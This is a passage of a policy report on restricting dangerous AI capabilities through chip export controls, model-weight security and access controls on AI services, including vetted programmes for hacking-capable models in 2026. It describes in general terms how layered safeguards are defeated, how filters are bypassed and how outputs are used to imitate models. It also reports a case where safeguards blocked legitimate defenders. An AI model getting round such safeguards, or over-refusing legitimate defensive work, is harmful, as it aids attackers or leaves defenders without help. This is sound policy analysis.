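Tracking where chips end up is much harder than knowing who bought them. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but used only about 1% of the chips, according to 2025 figures in HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Most of the other chips sold there went straight to other countries, usually for legitimate reasons. One Singapore company, Megaspeed, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The American government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist in November 2026 because it suspected the company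 of diverting chips to China, which Megaspeed denies.

#### Renting chips in another country

A company can also use chips without possessing them, by renting time on them in somebody else's data centre. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that American officials used to advise that selling computing power was not an export, since the provider sent the customer no equipment or software. Chinese companies took advantage of this. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

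The Commerce Department tried to close this gap on 16 November 2026. Its new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide companies from China and other restricted countries with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Most buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence too.

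The rule may be hard to enforce, because data centres have to find out who ultimately owns their customers. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation which found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. The rule may also be hard to defend in court. WilmerHale points out that the department had urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one, but Congress hasn't passed it.

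#### What chip controls would and wouldn't stop

None of this does much to stop terrorists directly, because a group could misuse an existing model with far fewer than 750 chips. Much research also needs far fewer. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two well-known models could be developed with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

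Chip controls can still help indirectly by limiting how many companies can train leading models, and so how many could have one stolen or release one to the public. This hasn't worked very well with Chinese companies, which publish many of the best open-weight models. Singh reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow into China. DePue made the claim in a social media post, so it needs checking. If he is right, the controls made those models more expensive or slower to build but did not prevent them.

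China is also building substitutes. Scher lists the Chinese manufacturer SMIC among the handful of companies that make cutting-edge chips. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* describes how American officials were already warning companies in May 2025 that using certain advanced Chinese chips could break export law. These chips can weaken the controls without matching Nvidia's, because a developer can use more of them and pay for the extra electricity. Horowitz and Kahn argue that export controls speed up the development of substitutes by giving the excluded country a reason to make its own. Chinese firms would probably have wanted their own chips anyway, but the controls guarantee customers for those chips.

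### Model weights

When a company trains a closed model, it starts with the only copy of the weights. It can limit which employees can access them and record who does. But accounting like the IAEA's for uranium would not reveal a theft, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place. Customs officers can't help much either, since even the largest downloadable models fit on a few ordinary hard drives.

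Weights can leak through hackers, employees or outsiders whom the company trusted. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly online. Nobody knows how often thieves have taken the weights of closed models. Companies have little reason to announce a theft and may not notice one, so a count of public cases would probably be too low.

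Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect weights well enough to stop terrorists and employees who might publish them because they believe it is right. Many of the measures are ordinary, such as giving access only to people who need it. They also want governments to help companies vet staff and share intelligence about hackers.

They consider protecting weights from a superpower implausible. They write that Chinese citizens make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies, and that many of their colleagues might not pass security vetting either. A company that dismissed all these people would send talent abroad, and it would also have to move its remaining staff somewhere isolated.

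They draw the line there, although it sounds defeatist, because a foreign government that steals the weights is only one more holder, and it has a country to lose if it provokes a war. If somebody publishes the weights, every terrorist group can have them permanently. This reasoning fits the earlier calculations about removing the most dangerous holders. However, it depends on the government keeping the stolen weights safe, and the government might lose them to another thief or publish them.

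#### Laws against exporting weights

If publication is the main danger, it makes little difference whether a thief or the developer publishes the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose an international agreement not to release the weights of any model that is as good at virology as an expert, but no such agreement exists.

In January 2025 the Biden administration created a narrower rule, the first export control on model weights, which covered "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". It left out open-weight models, presumably because a licence is pointless for a file that anyone can download. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Timewell (2026), a Japanese company that writes about export rules, officials formally removed the entry for weights in November 2026. In the meantime the government had used export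 law differently, in the June order that led Anthropic to take two models offline.

History gives reason to doubt that such laws work. Sherman (2026) argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods. In the 1990s, for example, the American government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Copies of one such program, PGP, spread abroad within months of its release in 1991, and the government gave up most of the controls in 2000.

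PGP's author wanted people to have it, though, while the developer of a closed model has commercial reasons to keep the weights secret. The case of encryption is therefore useful for predicting what happens after a release, but it is little help in judging whether a company can prevent a theft. The law probably makes the most difference when a company would otherwise choose to release a model.

Research ideas are harder to protect than weights because scientists carry them from job to job. Hatz describes work by the philosopher Toby Ord on how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. Ord concluded that even with the Manhattan Project's wartime security, AI developers' main ideas would leak and rival teams would be close behind. A competitor with enough chips could therefore build a similar model even if a company protected its weights perfectly.

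### Access through a company's service

A company that keeps its model's weights on its own computers and offers access as a service can restrict capabilities much more precisely than chip controls can. Chip controls affect everything a customer might do with a chip, from designing viruses to predicting the weather, while the company can block requests for help designing viruses and still allow weather prediction.

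Hendrycks and colleagues want several layers of protection. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters would check both the requests and the answers. Another safeguard would interrupt a model when its internal activity showed it was working on a weapon. Companies would also check customers' identities, so that a virologist could get help that an anonymous user could not, and anyone caught trying to defeat the safeguards would lose access. Hendrycks and colleagues say some systems have withstood tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded. That is good protection against a casual user, but less reassuring if the person who succeeds tells others how to do it.

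They want governments to test the safeguards, partly because companies don't have access to classified knowledge about weapons. They don't want a licensing system like the one for nuclear power stations, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. Instead, they would presume a developer partly responsible when someone uses its model to cause great harm. This would give companies a reason to improve their safeguards, but it might not work for the worst outcomes. A company couldn't pay for the damage caused by a pandemic, and if it expects to go bankrupt anyway, it has no financial reason to care how much more it owes.

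#### Customers who go elsewhere

The main weakness of restricting AI through services is that someone who is turned away can download an open-weight model and ask it privately as many times as they like. A customer turned away by a DNA company still has to find another supplier.

*Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025), written shortly after DeepSeek released a powerful open-weight model, argues that such models have made it impossible to detect misuse or enforce safeguards, and that controls based on nuclear inspection are no longer enough. It suggests taxing AI developers and users according to how much a model could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, as some governments tax carbon emissions. A tax might persuade a company to add safeguards or keep a dangerous model private. But someone would have to quantify the risk, and governments have found it difficult to tax even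 carbon emissions, which can be measured.

Companies that offer AI models as a service can still restrict access to capabilities that freely available models lack, so Pan and Cheng go too far when they treat restricting services as hopeless. Freely available models have usually been some months behind, so a restriction protects people from new capabilities for a while. After that, it mostly inconveniences honest customers.

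#### Copying a model through its outputs

A competitor can also use a service to improve its own model by training on the answers. This produces an imitation rather than a copy of the weights, but it can save the competitor a lot of work. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this with its models. It can be difficult to tell an imitator from a good customer, since both send many requests. A company that sells answers therefore has to accept some copying, and stricter rules on who can buy them will also lose it business.

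Imitation makes the three restrictions depend on one another. A developer with few chips has more reason to imitate another company's model, and if it succeeds and publishes its own model's weights, it undoes some of the original company's safeguards. Protecting a model's weights also doesn't fully restrict access to its capabilities, because others can imitate the model without them.

### Whether the nuclear comparison holds

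Horowitz and Kahn think this approach starts from a bad analogy between AI and nuclear weapons. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, that no input to it can be kept from others the way enriched uranium can, and that its strategic value is a matter of degree, whereas a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't.

Critics who object to restricting AI like nuclear technology are right that AI has far more uses. They point out that more physics PhDs would also make it easier for a country to build a bomb, and nobody regulates degrees as weapons. But DNA synthesis also has many uses, and companies can screen it for a small number of dangerous sequences. The objection is therefore strongest against chip controls, which can't separate one use from another, and weakest against screening by an AI service.

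*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to weapon grade or separating plutonium. The United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries that are meant to keep civilian programmes from doing either. AI has no similar line between civilian and weapons use, because the model that helps a chemist find a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

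The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is not always sharp. Japan separated its plutonium, which can also be used in weapons, for civilian purposes. The dispute over Iran has lasted more than twenty years partly because the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. But an inspector can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, and nobody has an equivalent way to measure whether an AI model is peaceful.

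#### Whether chips are excludable

Access to advanced chips can be restricted to some extent, so the claim that AI has no excludable input is too strong. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the success of nuclear controls to scarce and geographically concentrated raw materials, but many countries have uranium ore and most of them lack a plant to enrich it. Plants that make advanced chips are also scarce. Pakistan and North Korea eventually overcame their lack of enrichment plants, and China may overcome its shortage of chips. People smuggle chips because they can't easily buy them, so smuggling doesn't show that chips are impossible to restrict.

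Civilian demand is a more important difference. Hardly any civilian needs weapon-grade uranium, so authorities can treat almost every request as suspicious. Ordinary companies buy AI chips in large numbers, and a smuggler's order can look much like theirs. Chip companies also want to sell to as many customers as possible, while nobody has ever had a large commercial interest in selling weapon-grade uranium.

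#### Whether value rises by degrees

Horowitz and Kahn are mostly right that AI's strategic value rises by degrees, but this strengthens the case for chip controls. A thief who takes 1% of a plant's plutonium may have enough for several bombs, while smugglers who take 1% of the world's AI chips give their customers only about 1% of its computing power. A country that wants to stay ahead of a rival can therefore tolerate quite a lot of chip smuggling. Controls on weights fail after a single theft, because a stolen copy works as well as the original.

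Some dangers may also have a threshold of capability. A model that can get a novice through the hardest steps of making a virus might do nearly as much harm as a far more capable one. Horowitz and Kahn write mainly about competition between states, so the point about degrees is less relevant to the terrorists whom Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop. Horowitz and Kahn also accept that a breakthrough to superintelligence could give one country a lasting lead, though they consider this unproven.

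Their alternative is to rely on existing regulators and on standards bodies like the one for civil aviation. This would suit most uses of AI, such as bank loans and medical devices, but it offers little protection against a person who ignores standards. They say it is still uncertain whether AI helps such people make weapons, and the laboratory trial with novices gives this some support, at least for the models of mid-2025.

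#### What scholars take from nuclear history

Few researchers suggest copying the nuclear system outright. Hatz found that many of the 43 works in her review discuss an international agency for AI modelled on the IAEA, but most of these also stress its limits. Some borrow only the idea of controlling an input, with the caveats that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation, and that nuclear history has no parallel to the release of model weights. Mauricio Baker, who studied how states check compliance with nuclear arms treaties, is more hopeful. He thinks checks on AI could become about as manageable as nuclear checks if governments focus on hardware and start preparing the methods early.

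In one reviewed study, Boudreaux and colleagues draw a political warning from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal to hand control of nuclear technology to an international body. They argue that the Soviet Union refused because it believed the plan would preserve American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

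The American chip controls are aimed mainly at China, which is awkward for Hendrycks and colleagues. They hope that treating chips like uranium will encourage China to do the same, because neither country wants terrorists to have powerful AI. But a Chinese official asked to help track chips could reasonably suspect that the information would be used to take the chips away. The United States might have to choose between using chip controls to stay ahead of China and using them with China against terrorists.

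### Comparing the control points

A good control point is scarce, easy to see, hard to copy and of little interest to civilians. Nothing in AI has all four properties, as weapon-grade uranium does. Chips come closest, but civilians want so many of them that smuggling is hard to spot. The ratings below are rough judgements, and the rating for the scarcity of weights applies only until somebody releases or steals them.

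| Control point | Scarcity | Visibility | Ease of copying | Civilian demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-grade uranium | High: few countries can enrich it | Medium: plants are hard to hide, finished stockpiles are easy to hide | None | Very low |
| Pathogens | Low: many live in animals or soil | Low: a tiny sample is enough | High: they multiply | Medium: research and vaccines |
| Advanced chips | High: very few companies can make them | Medium: big data centres are visible, single servers are not | Low: copying one takes an advanced factory | Very high |
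| Weights of closed models | High, until a leak | Low: a copy leaves no gap | Very high | Medium: most customers want answers and don't need the file |
| Services | Medium: a few firms lead, but open-weight models follow | High to the company, low to anyone else | Medium: competitors can imitate the answers | Very high |

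## Estimating how long a restriction lasts and what the delay is for

Controls on chips, weights and services all weaken with time, at a rate that depends on what a government is trying to restrict. In April 2025, Toner distinguished the frontier of AI capability, which keeps advancing, from any fixed level of capability, which becomes cheaper for developers to reach.

Leading AI models cost more to train every year, so few companies can build them, which makes access to them easier to restrict. But any fixed capability gets harder to restrict every year. Toner writes that a task requiring a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

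Terrorism is a fixed-capability problem, because a group that wants help with a virus needs a model that is good enough and gains little from the best one. Toner compares the problem to a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

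### How long until an attacker can afford it

Suppose it costs A to train a model with some dangerous capability, and the people one worries about can spend B. If the cost falls by a factor of k each year, the number of years until they can afford it is:

ln(A/B) ÷ ln(k)

ln is the natural logarithm. The formula gives the number of times A must be divided by k to reach B.

Estimates of k are very uncertain. Researchers usually base them on how much computing power successive models needed to reach the same level of ability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites the standard estimate, by Ho and colleagues, of about 3-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. Using data on models from 2023 to 2025, the post gets either 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the results for different levels of ability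 are averaged. Its guess for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 200-fold.

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the computing power needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, possibly ten-fold or more. It warns that relaxing some doubtful statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The 6-fold rate below is just a middle value. The table shows how long the cost of that computing power would take to fall from $100 million to $100,000.

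| Yearly fall in cost | Wait |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10 years |
| 3-fold | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 3.9 years |
| 20-fold | 2.3 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years |
| 200-fold | 1.3 years |

The attacker's budget affects the wait less than the annual rate does. At 6-fold a year, an attacker with ten times as much money waits only 1.3 years less, while going from the 3-fold rate to the 60-fold rate shortens the wait by 4.6 years.

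The highest rates probably exaggerate how fast dangerous abilities get cheaper. A commenter on the forum version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found a yearly fall of 16-fold to 26-fold believable for the cost of reaching a given test score, but too high for progress in training methods. A developer can tune a small model to do well on familiar tests without giving it a larger model's breadth of skill. But rates based on computing power alone leave out the falling price of chips. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the cost of training to any given level falls about 1,000-fold in five years. That is roughly 4-fold a year, which would make the wait in this example five years.

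### What one open release does to the wait

All of these waits are for an attacker who has to train a model. If a developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, the attacker only has to run it. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. A four-month wait is 80% to 95% shorter than waits of 1.7 to 6.3 years.

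Cheaper training doesn't explain why the wait is only four months. If costs fall 6-fold a year, a $100 million model would still cost about $55 million four months later. The wait is short because a few rich companies choose to spend that much and give away the result, and it would lengthen again if they stopped. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, did hesitate to release its model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments. But by October the weights had been public for more than a month.

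The lag varies by skill. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks, including one that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. The better model, GLM-5.2, was four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the networks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Because AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, these figures don't show that the gap has widened.

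Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found a large gap on the hardest hacking tasks, even though Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model they had seen. The four-month estimate may therefore be right for routine work but too short for the most dangerous tasks.

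More recent results suggest that attackers may not need to close the whole gap. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, relaying a November 2026 report in *WIRED*, describes tests by the evaluation company Vals on simulated networks. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%. Each attempt cost two or three dollars with DeepSeek and 17 to 46 dollars with OpenAI's model, so an attacker could afford many more tries with the weaker model.

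### What people can do with the delay

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and that forecasters could lengthen it by warning early enough for preparations to start before the capability exists. If forecasters saw a capability coming a year ahead and open models matched it six months after it appeared, defenders would have 18 months to prepare.

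Early warning seems possible, at least sometimes. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports that researchers in early 2025 predicted a score of 87% on a well-known programming test by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic then reported 93% for Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. But one good forecast of a test score is weak evidence, and a hospital can't use a score to work out what to fix.

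#### Software

A company that repairs a software flaw can send the patch to millions of computers within days, but someone still has to install it on them. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that most attacks use known flaws that organisations have not yet repaired. Their IT staff often need to test a patch first in case it crashes something, and many patches require taking a system offline. They have good reason to be careful, since a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world in 2024.

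Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic found that Mythos could turn eight of 18 recent patches for the Firefox browser into working attacks without human help. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a similar result from October 2026 for GLM-5.3, which anyone can run. It built attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from patches that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. In these cases, attackers could start work before users had anything to install.

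Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) predicts that cyber defence will take years to catch up. If so, a buffer of four to eight months is enough to repair the most widely used programs but not to modernise every water company that runs them.

#### Biology

The fastest biological defences are slower than that. Covid vaccines set a record, and still took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to the first approvals in Britain and the United States. Giving roughly half the world's population a full course took about another year. Nobody can make a matching vaccine for a virus that does not exist yet, so Toner suggests preparing things that would help against many pathogens, such as broad antiviral drugs, a universal flu vaccine and stocks of protective equipment. A government can buy masks in advance if factories have spare capacity,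 but a new drug usually needs many years of research and trials.

In April 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had just said its models were on the cusp of doing so. The new American rules on DNA orders take full effect 30 months later, in October 2027. They may still be in time, since the laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models. But that would be because progress was slower than she feared, since every recorded open-weight lag is far shorter than 30 months.

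### How the balance of attack and defence shifts

Whether a delay helps in the long run depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage once both have the same tools. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that in some kinds of conflict, increasing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their discussion of software flaws shows why. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them separately, with the same chance of finding each one. The attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed.

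| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a flaw the defender missed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9.5% |

The danger is greatest when attackers and defenders are both moderately good at finding flaws. If both search badly, the attacker usually finds nothing, and if both search very well, the defender has repaired nearly everything. A new AI model that doubles everyone's success could therefore increase the danger now, even if a much better model would reduce it later. If both sides use the same model, they will also tend to find the same flaws, so it matters who searches first, which is a good reason to let defenders start early.

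The table assumes that the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If a user fails to install one patch in ten, the figure in the last row rises from 9.5% to about 68%, and even perfect searching by both sides leaves the user with a 65% chance of having an exploitable flaw. Faster patching may therefore do more good than better searching once the search is good enough. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a possible later stage in which organisations use AI agents to find and repair flaws in software they have bought, without waiting for the seller.

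The hopeful half of the argument has some historical support. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that automated tools anyone could download surpassed people at finding flaws years ago. Defenders gained a lot from these tools, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the spread of the internet first brought a bad period in which 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

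Something like that bad period may have begun in 2026. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) considers GLM-5.3 the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos. In early October he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. Later that month, so many critical flaws in popular software were disclosed that people began to speak of "Black October". Lambert mostly stood by his view but said he was nervous about it. Disclosed flaws can be repaired, so the disclosures may be a sign that defenders are catching up. But reported hacks also rose, and it is too early to say whether attackers or defenders have gained more.

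Biology may never reach the stage that favours defenders. A program has a limited number of flaws, and each repair removes one. Nobody can update the human body this way, and an attacker could choose or design a pathogen that existing vaccines don't cover. Clean air and good masks are more promising because they work against almost anything that spreads through the air.

### If defence cannot catch up

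If no adequate defence will ever exist, a temporary restriction only postpones the harm, but the delay still reduces risk while it lasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts estimated that certain AI abilities would raise the yearly chance of a major epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. Holding those abilities back for six months would therefore avoid about 0.6 percentage points of risk, once. A defence that permanently halved the increase would avoid about 0.6 points every year. A restriction that never failed would avoid about 1.2 points every year, which makes a lasting restriction attractive if anyone can maintain one.

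The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagined, as an example, an easy way for anyone to make a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. If only one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, that would be about 8,000 people today.

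Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate on global problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom didn't claim to have proved the hypothesis, but he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it was false.

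He also described how a government might stop every home bomb-maker. Each person would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, software would look for suspicious behaviour, and officials would check what it flagged and send help or police. The system would have to cover every country, because someone could build a bomb in any place left unwatched. Bostrom knew that such surveillance could help a tyrant, and he presented it as a way to survive an extreme case, not a policy for today.

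#### The cost of enforcement

AI makes this more than a thought experiment, because a government would have to watch more people as the cost of a given capability falls. It would need to watch only a few companies when the capability costs $100 million, but tens of millions of homes once it costs as much as a gaming computer. Toner expects such a regime to become more invasive and less effective as costs fall, and she objects that some people concerned with AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term solution.

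Kapoor and Narayanan make a related objection in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not happened, restricts people who would not cause them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They fear that each step would lead to the next. Open-weight models would defeat chip controls, so a government that began with those controls might go on to restrict the models, license each release or even control where researchers can move. They ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop. This is a fair demand, and it should be easy to meet for supporters who want only a year or two of delay.

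They also argue that restriction is brittle. If a country relies on it and a breakthrough makes training cheap, the country loses its main protection at once and has built no other defences. Spreading defences across hospitals, power grids and laboratories avoids this risk but requires many agencies to do their ordinary jobs well. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government has a poor record at this, which is one reason drastic action against a few companies looks tempting.

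These objections show that lasting restriction would do harm, but they don't show that the world could survive without it. Toner acknowledges that her strategy might fail if progress is very fast or the necessary defences are too hard to build. If a black ball did turn up, patches and objections about liberty would not help much. But nobody has shown that any AI model is one, and a government could use the same surveillance to entrench itself whether or not the danger was real.

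The disagreement is also narrower than it sounds, because Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan all recommend screening DNA orders and controlling dangerous materials. They count these measures as resilience, but the measures also restrict access, and they can last much longer than restrictions on a model. Checking the customers of a few hundred DNA companies is far less intrusive than searching every computer, and it still works after the model's weights have spread. Once a cyberattacker has a model and a computer, they may need nothing else that an outsider could withhold, so defenders have to use the delay to improve their defences.

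### Signs of a wasted delay

In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) compare restricted access with China's zero-Covid policy. Lockdowns kept the virus out for about two years, but China's vaccines were less potent than the best foreign ones and too few elderly people took them. When the policy ended, a great many people died. A restriction on access can also look successful while it holds, so judging it requires looking at what protections people are building in the meantime.

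In software, an early sign of trouble is that people find flaws faster than they repair them. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that this happened after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Anthropic had given selected companies early access so they could repair their software first, but the new models sped up the search for flaws much more than the repairs. Counting discovered flaws is therefore a poor way to judge whether the delay is working. The number of computers still running the flawed software would be a better measure.

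Another sign is that help goes to the organisations that need it least. Ee and Kraprayoon note that the first companies to get Mythos were among the best defended in the world, while hospitals, ports and water companies often lack the staff to use such a model even if they get access. They want governments to choose the most important defenders first, pay for tools that suit those defenders and send engineers to install them. One American programme is rightly spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital equipment, but it covers only one sector in one country.

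A restriction can also hinder defenders. When intruders broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, but the safeguards blocked them. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* reports that the staff had to use Chinese open-weight models instead. If this happens often, the restriction is hindering the people the delay was supposed to help.

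In biology, unfilled stockpiles and late rules are signs that a government is wasting the time a restriction gives it. The United States handed out tens of millions of masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and had still not replaced most of them when Covid arrived. A government that restricts a biology AI model for a year should be able to say how many masks it bought that year and how many DNA suppliers began screening their orders.

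Officials also need to know when the delay will end. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a voluntary American scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of new models reportedly covers certain closed models but, so far, no open-weight ones. The delay ends when open-weight models with these abilities are released, so a government that reviews only closed models may not learn that it has ended until the first attack.

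## Deciding who gets access: vetted programmes and government orders in 2026

For most of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided who could use their strongest models for hacking and biology. The US government overruled Anthropic for 18 days in June.

Anderljung and Hazell offer a test for whether to restrict a capability. They describe misuse as a chain in which a person obtains a capability, uses it to cause harm, and then faces a response. Governments and companies can intervene at any point, for example by refusing access, filtering out harmful messages or prosecuting the sender. Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to intervene late, when it is clearer what the person did with the model. They think it is right to restrict the capability itself if later measures don't work well enough, the harm is large, and the restriction can stop misuse without blocking much legitimate use.

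For AI models that can hack, the later measures are weak, because repairs are slow and many criminals live where foreign police can't reach them. The harm is also large. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, with the caveat that the figure is hard to estimate.

It is difficult to block misuse without also blocking legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of someone asking for the most effective ways to hack a particular network. A criminal and the network's own security staff could type the same words, so a filter that checks only the question has to allow both requests or block both. Vetted access avoids this problem by checking the person.

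### Which capability to restrict, and where

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at hacking. It initially withheld the model from the public, even for uses unrelated to hacking, because it did not yet have filters that could block only the dangerous answers.

By June, Anthropic had a narrower way to restrict access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that the company released Fable 5 to everyone, with filters that pass some hacking and biology questions to a weaker model. Approved users could have Mythos 5 instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the November versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards.

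On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The filters therefore seem to hinder most scientists very little, although one test can't show how often a working microbiologist runs into a refusal. The design's weakness is that anyone who finds a way round Fable's filters gets something close to Mythos without applying for access.

OpenAI trains separate models that refuse less. It launched GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May for companies that protect critical infrastructure. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the first version was meant to refuse less than ordinary GPT-5.5 without being much more skilled. Its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, also had extra training in finding flaws and building attacks.

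OpenAI compared its models on its own set of advanced hacking requests. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of them, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. OpenAI has two tiers of approval, and the lower one raised the 1.5% only to 2%. So the lower tier may help with everyday defence, but an impostor who got it would have hardly any help with the most dangerous requests.

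Approval can also be limited to one subject. A security team that Anthropic approves for hacking work still faces the ordinary biology filters, and no approved user may use the models for extortion or to knock services offline. Anthropic normally keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. Investigators could use these records to identify a vetted user who turned out to be an attacker, which fits Anderljung and Hazell's advice that a restriction on access should also help whoever has to respond later.

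### Who gets in

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos Preview, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

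On 6 October Anthropic extended its separate programme for security professionals to the Mythos models and published detailed admission rules. These are the three tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as they stood at the start of December. A red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

| Tier | Who can apply | What they must show | Target for a decision |
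|---|---|---|---|
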